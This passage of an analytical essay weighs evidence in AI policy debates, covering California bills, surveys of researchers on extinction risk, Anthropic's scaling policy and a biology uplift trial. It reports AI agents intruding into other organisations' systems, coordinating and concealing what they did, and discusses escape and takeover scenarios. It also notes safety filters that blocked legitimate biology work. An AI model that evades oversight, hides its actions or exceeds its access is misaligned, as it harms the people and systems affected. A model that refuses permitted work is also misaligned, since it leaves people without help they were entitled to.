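The earlier calculation about the value of waiting supports their main point, but it also shows that rules that produce information can strengthen the case for postponing restrictions. When a precaution costs 10 units and the danger has a 20% chance of being real, waiting is better if the harm a real danger would do meanwhile is below 40*q*, where *q* is the chance of learning the truth. Suppose that harm is 15 units. If *q* is 0.2, the limit is 8 and the government should act at once. If a reporting rule raises *q* to 0.6, the limit is 24 and waiting becomes the better choice. People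 who sincerely want to wait should therefore be among the strongest supporters of such rules.

The argument is weakest on the burden of extra paperwork, which Casper and colleagues call "practically negligible" compared with the long list of risks to society. They should compare it with the part of those risks that the paperwork would remove, but they do not estimate that. The two kinds of rule can also be hard to separate. If a company had to wait for an independent assessor's report before releasing a model, a slow assessor could in effect ban it.

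### Is this tobacco again?

Casper and colleagues compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the campaigns over tobacco and the climate. They challenge readers to identify three unlabelled quotations that urge caution about acting. The quotations come from a cancer doctor's testimony to Congress in 1965, Fred Singer's writing on the climate in 1990, and what Lofgren and her colleagues wrote about SB 1047 in 2024. They sound alike, but someone could make the same quiz from people who correctly doubted that saccharin caused cancer in humans. Similar wording is only a reason to check the premises.

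The comparison is strongest for industry's influence on research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023, and most academic computer scientists have at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. Five of the seventeen signatories of the 2024 statement had company ties that it did not list, including one who was Meta's vice president of AI research. The statement later mentioned that some affiliations were missing but did not name them. Readers should have been told about these ties, but the ties do not make the signatories' argument wrong.

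Other parts of the comparison fail:

- By 1954 several studies had compared lung cancer patients with other people. Nobody can do an equivalent study of a catastrophe that has not happened, so doubts about its probability are more reasonable than the cigarette companies' doubts were.
- The cigarette companies recognised evidence of harm in private while disputing it in public. Leading AI companies have publicly warned that their products could be dangerous, and some critics accuse them of exaggerating.
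- The people asking for more evidence about AI disagree about much else. Lofgren wanted action on discrimination, while Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser whom Casper and colleagues quote, thought there was too little evidence of AI discrimination to justify any.

Casper and colleagues warn against treating this group as a single camp. But they end by quoting S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because governments demand proof that a medicine works before a company may sell it, which makes companies do the research.

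### Who brings the evidence?

Companies that want policy to follow the evidence might be expected to provide evidence themselves. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments that organisations and individuals sent to US federal agencies about AI. Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses did.

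Tran and colleagues say this conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. The finding is evidence against the theory that companies influence regulators by overwhelming them with technical material, at least through comments alone. It is weaker evidence of a double standard, because the study did not check whether the businesses that cited little were the ones demanding evidence. A company can also supply useful facts about its own systems without citing anything. Companies may also leave citing sources to trade associations, which cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses did.

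Tran and colleagues note that the industry has an enormous advantage over other groups in channels other than comments, such as lobbying, congressional testimony and the media. They did not measure these channels.

### From the veto to reporting laws

In June 2025, the experts Newsom had asked for advice delivered *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). They took a broader view of evidence than the critics of SB 1047 had, counting predictions, simulations and historical cases as well as observed harm. They used tobacco to argue for public transparency and clear standards, and the energy industry to argue that simulations can be useful evidence before damage occurs. The energy case only partly supports the argument about simulations. Exxon's projections were good because they rested on well-understood physics, and there is no equally reliable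 theory of what future AI systems will do.

The report recommended that companies disclose more about their models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that governments collect reports of harm. It took no position on any bill. Its lead writers included Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the 2024 statement, and they cited the need for policies that generate evidence, so the two sides of the 2024 argument had moved closer together. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which international experts wrote for governments, describes the dilemma the lead writers were trying to resolve, which is that governments may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act early but may be unprepared if they wait.

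In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. Nearly all of these rules govern process. The law does not require independent audits, so the state still depends heavily on what companies choose to test. New York adopted a similar law that December.

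Congress has moved more slowly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and in December President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2026 that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides support.

### The seven tests

These scores apply to what each speaker argued, with the same symbols as in the earlier table:

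| Claim | Specification | Size | Symmetry | Resolution | Stability | Consistency | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowen: nobody can foresee the effects, so go ahead | no | no | no | no | ? | partly | partly |
| Alexander: uncertainty does not imply safety | partly | no | partly | no | ? | ? | — |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: the probabilities are too unreliable for policy | partly | partly | partly | yes | yes | ? | partly |
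| Lofgren: SB 1047 lacks a basis in evidence | partly | no | no | partly | ? | ? | partly |
| Newsom: regulate, but only with better analysis | partly | no | partly | yes | yes | ? | partly |
| Casado: wait until the marginal risk is clear | no | no | no | partly | ? | ? | no |
| Bommasani and colleagues, 2024: committal policies need strong evidence | partly | no | ? | yes | yes | ? | partly |
| Casper and colleagues: ignorance favours process rules | yes | no | partly | yes | ? | ? | partly |

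Cowen gets "partly" for consistency because he funded the safety research he said he supported. Alexander's 33% has no date, so nobody could say when it had failed. Narayanan and Kapoor meet the resolution criterion because they want forecasts of measurable milestones and tests of how AI changes people's work, and they made predictions meant to show whether AI is behaving like earlier technologies. Casper and colleagues meet the specification criterion because anyone can check whether a government has adopted one of their fifteen goals, but they do not estimate how much the rules would reduce the danger.

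The column for consistency is nearly empty because outsiders have no archive of AI companies' internal documents like the one that exposed the cigarette makers. Such an archive would matter a great deal for assessing the companies that build the models, but it would reveal little about Cowen or Lofgren, who had no secret test results.

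## AI, 2023 to 2026: uncertainty as a reason for alarm

In May 2023 the heads of the AI developers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with many others, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. The Center kept the text short to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks. But someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 60% could both have signed, and the statement gave no date and recommended no particular measure.

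In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress. They saw a "real risk" that AI would improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down together.

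The employees supplied most of the premises for this alarm argument. They wanted the ability to slow down, which costs far less than slowing down, so the break-even probability is low. Suppose the tools would cost $2 billion and would save $200 billion if a slowdown became necessary. They would be worth developing if the chance of needing them were above 1%. The employees gave no such figures, and the tools would carry risks, since a government could use them to protect favoured companies. But if the speed of progress is uncertain and the tools take years to develop, there is good reason to start early.

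### Surveys of AI researchers

Much of the evidence that experts are worried comes from a series of surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group. For the 2023 survey, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. The 2,778 who took part were 15% of those contacted. Most received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of human extinction or some "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

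| Cause and period | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Loss of control is only one way AI could destroy humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet researchers asked about loss of control gave a median probability twice as high as those asked about AI destroying humanity in any way. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording probably influenced the answers. The same researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but did not give them the same chance at every occupation until 2116.

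Wording can matter far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk almost a million times lower after seeing the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that researchers have observed this effect only once. It adds that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally answer 0% or 1% than 5%, which seems right.

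Critics also suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents who had given little thought to the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median answer, 5%. This is good evidence that researchers who were already worried did not produce the result. It also suggests that many respondents gave a first impression.

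The result for all the researchers surveyed depends on how the 85% who did not respond would have answered. About 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done so, it is false that most of the researchers see such a risk. That would take only a modest difference between the two groups. But if non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to give such an answer, a third of all the researchers would still have given it. The share would fall below a tenth only if fewer than 2% of non-respondents would have given that answer.

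So the survey is weak evidence that the risk is 5% but strong evidence against the claim that nobody in the field takes it seriously. The results also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60% when organisers put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

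Researchers may have become more cautious since 2023, when about 35% thought slower progress would be best for humanity and 38% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys used different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

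### Where the individual probabilities come from

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists probabilities of catastrophe from eleven well-known people. They range from less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligent AI is impossible to control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates 10% to 25%.

These people are estimating different things. The list gives 46% for Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. That was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future, in any way, within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. A reader who compares his 46% with someone else's probability of extinction will overestimate how much the two disagree.

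Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast and find out where such disagreements come from. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly about what would happen next and what would cause it, and rarely about current facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but it is still useful to separate these sources of disagreement.

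An estimate of extinction can be broken into steps in the same way. The figures here are invented, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step, within ten years | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes capable enough to escape human control | 80% | 60% |
| AI systems act against people on a large scale | 50% | 20% |
| People fail to stop them, and humanity dies out | 25% | 2% |
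| All three | 10% | 0.24% |

The forecasters' totals differ by a factor of about 40. Most of that difference comes from the last step, which has the least evidence, and readers can't see this when a forecaster publishes only the total.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had intruded into other organisations' computers. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt", according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

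Other researchers supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team studying how to make AI behave as intended, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave a chance of at least 10% and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

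Amodei then called for companies to improve their models more slowly. President Trump rejected this, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". The public was closer to Amodei. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls are evidence of support for a slowdown but not of how dangerous AI is.

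### Do the companies benefit from fear?

Some critics think that AI companies encourage these warnings to avoid regulation. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI executives with the cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel. The cigarette makers asked for more evidence of present harm, whereas AI executives draw attention to possible future harm. He argues that the focus on future harm makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor, and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made.

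Kayser-Bril's main evidence is timing. Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened AI companies' profits. No executive who signed the call kept to the moratorium. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the warning about extinction and praising the industry's voluntary rules.

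That sequence could be a strategy of distraction, but it also fits sincere worry after a year of rapid progress. A company that stopped alone would lose ground without making the world much safer, so continuing does not prove its leaders were lying. Musk's conduct is harder to excuse, because he launched a new AI company within months. OpenAI also looks inconsistent, since its chief executive signed the extinction statement and the company opposed California's SB 1047 the following year. Anthropic, by contrast, said the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs.

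Kayser-Bril interprets requests for more evidence as the tobacco strategy and warnings of danger as its replacement, which leaves a company with little it could say to show good faith. It would be fairer to judge each company by the binding rules it supports. Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, comes closer to this by accusing technology leaders of calling for regulation in public and lobbying against it in private. He estimates that the industry spent over $40 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, but that total doesn't show what the companies were lobbying for.

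The science writer Philip Ball makes a different criticism in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He complains that journalists let the industry set the terms of the debate and assume that people who build a technology must know best what it will do. The companies did not invent the fear of extinction, and Ball himself mentions earlier warnings from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking. But he is right about expertise, because building a language model teaches a researcher little about how societies respond to disasters.

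Benthall (2026) makes this point more precisely in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. He treats risk as the chance of a hazard multiplied by the value of what is exposed and by its vulnerability. If the fear is that someone will use AI to design a virus, the direct hazard is the virus, and epidemiologists know more than AI researchers about how many people it could kill. Benthall would therefore spend more on public health, which would also help against viruses designed without AI. He also asks which outcomes are "similarly bad" to extinction, which is a fair question about the survey wording too.

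### Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) calls the theories about corporate motives "clearly false". One of his arguments is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey, announced in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* as the latest in the series. More than half of the respondents, mostly academics, saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment.

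Several insiders also risked or gave up money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions. LeCun, who is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so people who offer reassurance could have a financial motive as easily as people who raise alarm.

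Alexander also argues that the leaders who now warn of catastrophe were doing so before they had anything to sell. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence in a recorded debate in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he worried publicly about an arms race and hoped that companies could cooperate on safety.

This is strong evidence against the theory that executives invented the danger in 2023. It is weaker evidence that the people warning of extinction were independent of AI companies and of one another. Alexander says that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's highest award with LeCun, was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked for Google until 2023. Many of the people who warn of extinction have also influenced one another for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same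 number of independent opinions would be. Amodei, for example, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic people in the field, in 2013 and later worked with Christiano.

Sincere people can also promote their own interests. An executive who fears extinction may still prefer rules that only large companies can afford to follow, and a warning may distract legislators from discrimination whatever the speaker intended. Ball thinks that the industry's leaders have come to believe their own myth, so evidence that they are sincere doesn't rebut his argument. Sincerity also doesn't show that a probability of 10% is accurate.

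### Failed doomsdays and existing laws

The R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* compares warnings about AI with the Mayan calendar prophecy that the world would end in 2012 and with a climate activist's apparent forecast of an apocalypse by 2023. The author, Marc Hyden, concludes that companies should regulate themselves.

Alarming forecasts often fail, which is a reason to ask for good evidence. But the Mayan prophecy was not based on evidence, so we can learn little about AI from its failure. The year 2000 forecasts are a better comparison because they concerned a real fault in computers. Even a long list of failed extinction predictions is a biased sample, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. Hyden also warns that a ban would help China and harm the economy, a concern that matters more to the decision than the Mayan prophecy.

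Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, doubts both self-regulation and a comprehensive new law. He points out that self-regulation has mostly succeeded in industries that can do the public relatively little harm. He also argues that "there is no 'one' AI", only tools that people use in medicine, commerce, defence and other fields, and that existing laws can cover these tools with some changes.

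Lind's approach suits a faulty medical device or a fraudulent advertisement better than an agent that breaks out of its developer's tests, because the agent is not yet a product in any particular industry. Courts can punish a company after the damage is done, and the prospect of punishment may make it more careful, but this deterrent is weaker if the worst outcome would leave nobody to sue.

### Can anyone prove the warnings wrong?

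The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that predictions of AI catastrophe are unscientific. He asked what hypothesis anyone could test, what would falsify it, and how people would know they were getting close to danger.

Waiting to see whether humanity survives is a poor way to test these forecasts, because survival would be only weak evidence and nobody would be left to record extinction. Suppose an observer thinks the worried forecaster and the sceptic in the earlier table are equally likely to be right. The forecaster gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving ten years, and the sceptic gives it 99.76%. If humanity survives those ten years, the observer should lower the probability that the forecaster is right only from 50% to about 47%.

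But sceptics' claims are just as hard to test. A decade of survival would not show that LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% was right. Andreessen wrote that AI would not come alive any more than a toaster would, but he did not say what AI would have to do to change his mind.

The earlier steps are easier to check, beginning with the speed of progress. In 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI assistance three years later, in November 2026. This is evidence that researchers underestimated progress in mathematics. It makes the first step more likely, but it is also a reason to distrust the same people's forecasts of extinction, which could be too high or too low.

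Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports other forecasts, of how long a software task AI will be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median forecasts of experts, experienced forecasters and the public were all between 3 and 3.5 hours. Anyone can score these forecasts in January 2027 because they specify a measure and a date.

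The agent incidents are relevant to the second step. In the most serious case, many agents coordinated with one another and tried to conceal what they had done. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the case, as writing that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nobody can check that percentage because it has no unit, but the incidents themselves are evidence. In the 2023 survey, 82% of respondents thought it likely that some advanced systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Of eleven traits, respondents rated taking actions to gain power the least likely. The incidents fit the first expectation 17 years early. Whether they contradict the second depends on whether the agents wanted access for its own sake or as a means to finish a task.

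Suppose such incidents were three times as likely on the worried forecaster's view as on the sceptic's. An observer who began undecided should become 75% confident in the worried forecaster's view, and the weighted average of the two estimates would rise from about 5% to 7.6%. The incidents would change the observer's mind far more than ten years of survival would. The factor of three is a guess, and a sceptic could answer that careless testing explains the incidents just as well.

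The incidents provide less evidence about the third step. People discovered and investigated these intrusions, which is mildly reassuring, although Cotra warns that future agents could hide their tracks better. Both sides could make the next incident more informative by saying beforehand what they expect. A worried researcher could say how many failed attempts by outside testers to provoke an escape would reassure them, and a sceptic could say what kind of escape would alarm them.

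### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Some fears about AI can be checked within days. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

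By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The prevention problem applies here too, and some attackers may also have broken in unnoticed, since five days is a short time to find a careful intruder.

The decoys showed that the flaws could be exploited and that someone was trying to exploit them, so the danger was real. They did not show how many ordinary websites would have been broken into. Researchers could investigate this by looking at websites whose owners installed the fixes late, much as Quiggin looked at countries that had hardly prepared for the year 2000. If few of those websites were broken into, the fear of mass attacks was probably exaggerated.

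Limiting access was still reasonable. Suppose a day of limited access costs an organisation $100,000 and a break-in would cost it $10 million. The precaution is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than one percentage point. It is also easy to reverse, and the organisation could expect to know much more within a week.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November, technology failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The outages drew attention to AI, although the government and the companies said there was no evidence that they were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Microsoft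 also said that AI had not caused its outage.

Whether five such failures in a week could plausibly be a coincidence depends on how common they are. If they happen independently at an average rate of one a week, the chance of five or more in a given week is about 0.4%, and the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 17%. If the average is two a week, that yearly chance is about 94%. Inferring a hidden cause from the cluster therefore requires knowing the usual rate, including outages that received little attention.

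The lack of evidence for an attack is some evidence that there wasn't one, because the organisations could examine their own records and would probably have noticed a crude attack. It is weaker evidence against a skilful attack, especially after only a few days. The companies also had a reason to play down any security failure, so an independent investigation would provide better evidence.

The NSA's outage had an indirect connection with AI. Organisations were hurrying to repair flaws that AI had found, and hasty repairs can break working systems. The US director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for the outage. Fear of attack can therefore lead to repairs that cause some of the disruption they are meant to prevent, as the faulty year 2000 repair to the Pentagon's satellite system did. That risk matters when deciding how fast to install a fix, but it does not show that leaving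 the flaw open would have been safer.

### Scoring the claims

The symbols have the same meanings as before:

| Claim | Specification | Size | Symmetry | Resolution | Stability | Consistency | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories, 2023: extinction risk should be a global priority | no | no | ? | no | ? | partly | no |
| Grace and colleagues: many AI researchers see a serious risk | partly | partly | yes | yes | yes | ? | — |
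| Employees, July 2026: develop tools for slowing down | partly | no | ? | partly | ? | ? | partly |
| Coxon: AI could be out of control by the end of 2027 | partly | no | ? | partly | ? | yes | ? |
| Hubinger: over 10% chance of extinction within a decade | yes | no | ? | no | ? | ? | — |
| Kayser-Bril: companies use future risks to avoid regulation | partly | no | no | no | ? | ? | — |
| Ball: the industry has imposed the story of extinction | no | no | partly | no | ? | ? | — |
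| Hyden: earlier doomsdays failed, so let companies regulate themselves | no | no | no | no | ? | ? | partly |
| Lind: existing laws, with changes, are enough | partly | no | partly | no | ? | ? | partly |
| Andreessen: nobody can test the warnings | partly | no | no | no | ? | ? | — |
| Alexander: the warnings are not a corporate plot | yes | partly | partly | partly | ? | ? | — |
| Website owners: PHP attacks could outrun the fixes | yes | partly | ? | yes | ? | yes | yes |
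| Officials and companies: no evidence links the outages | yes | ? | ? | partly | ? | ? | — |

Grace and colleagues do well on symmetry because they also asked about extremely good outcomes. They do well on stability because they have kept nearly the same questions since 2016. Hubinger specified an event, a probability and a period, but even a clear forecast can be impossible to check in time. Website owners pass the decision test because they took an easy, temporary precaution against a danger they could describe.

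Coxon passes the consistency test because he gave up his job. He only partly passes the specification test because he set a deadline without saying what "out of control" would look like. If he listed the events that would count, readers could score his prediction in about thirteen months.

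## AI, 2023 to 2026: uncertainty about what models can do

AI developers can test whether a model helps people do something dangerous, though nobody can run a test for human extinction. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safety precautions to the results of such tests of its models. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research institute GovAI, that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies. The tests have been less conclusive than Anthropic expected. The company cited this uncertainty as a reason to strengthen its safeguards and, nine months later, as a reason to weaken its promises.

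### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer has said in advance will trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for weapons covered any model with "the ability to significantly assist" people with a basic technical education in obtaining, producing or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company that sets such a threshold early will find it harder to argue against applying it later, when a delay would cost money.

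Developers look for uplift, the extra success at a dangerous task that comes from an AI model's help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes asking novices to simulate the task, some with the model and some without, and comparing how many succeed. Such trials are slow, so companies start with biology quizzes.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. It gives the model a test that 99% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones would pass. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 2%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 22%. After a pass, the company can truthfully say "we cannot rule it out", but it has little new evidence that the model is dangerous. To say "we found it", the company would need a result that a harmless model was unlikely to produce.

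Anthropic explained in 2025 that its policy required stronger safeguards if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. The company therefore had to show that a model was safe enough to go without those safeguards, as the law requires a drug maker to show that a new medicine is safe.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. The company wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether the model needed the safeguards but "could not rule out the need". Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor on weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

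The company had also run trials in which people spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Experts gave much higher marks to those who had Claude's help than to those who had only the internet, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). But even with a good plan, making a weapon takes a lot of hands-on laboratory skill. A laboratory pilot in 2024 had found no uplift from an earlier model, but it was weak evidence either way because it involved only eight people, all of whom did well at fairly basic work.

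Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, described the decision carefully when Perrigo interviewed him for *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*: "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky." He also said that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID and that the company's modelling suggested this "might be possible". Readers are likely to remember the reference to COVID without the qualification.

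"We cannot rule it out" is true of nearly everything, but it can still convey some information when the method used could have given the opposite answer, as Anthropic's could. The company also tested a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, and judged that it was not close to the threshold. Anthropic said it might remove the new safeguards from Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

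The safeguards included programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous biology, and more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model. Suppose, using invented figures, that they cost $50 million a year and would halve the risk that the model helps someone cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. They would then be worth the money if the probability of that catastrophe without them were above 0.01% a year. Anthropic did not need to know much about the probability to justify acting, because the possible loss was so large and the precaution fairly cheap.

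The precaution also hindered biologists with harmless questions. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on a later model, Claude Fable 5, by about 85% because they were stopping too much legitimate work, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The company still blocked work such as virology and toxicology.

### The "zone of ambiguity", February 2026

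By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a model was low, but that these tests were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and said that its uncertainty weakened its case when it asked governments and other companies to act. This was one of three reasons it gave for restructuring its policy. The others were a political climate hostile to regulation and future safeguards that no company could achieve alone. The research organisation RAND called one security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

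Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risk acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if necessary, and the company dropped it in the new version. It kept the safeguards it had introduced for Opus 4, but turned some of the stronger measures it had promised into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

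Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. They also report that the company argued the old policy gave it a reason not to admit crossing a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a very expensive response.

Their first reaction to the change was "rather negative", but they came to think that an honest, weaker policy was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They still worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse. A pause would have been a believable warning because it would have hurt the company, whereas a company can publish a worrying report and release the model anyway. They added that if the real problem is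 competition, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was much more critical, complaining in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "precise language becomes vague language, throughout". The new policy often calls for a "strong argument" that a model will not cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. Mowshowitz thought the old safety levels were meant to constrain the company, and he agreed with *Time* magazine's description of the change as dropping a flagship safety pledge.

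### Can the same doubt justify both decisions?

It can, because the measures have very different costs. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units:

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it prevents | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards on one model | 1 | half | 0.2% |
| A pause by one company | 50 | a tenth | 50% |
| A pause by every leading company | 200 | all | 20% |

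If the evidence allows any probability between 1% and 30%, the safeguards are worth having across that whole range and a lone pause is not. Only the decision about a joint pause depends on narrowing the range. On these invented figures, Anthropic was right that ambiguity most weakens the case for collective action.

But the lone pause fails in this table mainly because it would prevent only a tenth of the risk, since competitors would carry on. If it prevented half the risk, its break-even probability would be 10%, and ambiguity about biology would no longer be a reason to reject it. Anthropic's forecast about its competitors therefore matters more to the decision than its doubts about the tests. The forecast is plausible, and Williams and Freund largely accept it, but it also suits a company that loses customers when it pauses.

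The old policy was also written for this kind of uncertainty. It treated a model as dangerous until Anthropic had shown otherwise, so more ambiguity should have led to more caution. Anthropic kept that rule where it had proved manageable but dropped it where following it might have meant stopping. Unlike the cigarette companies, Anthropic announced and explained the change before reaching the policy's more demanding levels. Still, people who had relied on the old policy had good reason to trust Anthropic's next promise less.

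### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with this kind of laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that used harmless materials but together resembled the work of making a virus. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models included Claude Opus 4 and had no safety filters.

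The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). Because so few succeeded, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model:

| Measure | Success with AI, relative to success without it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
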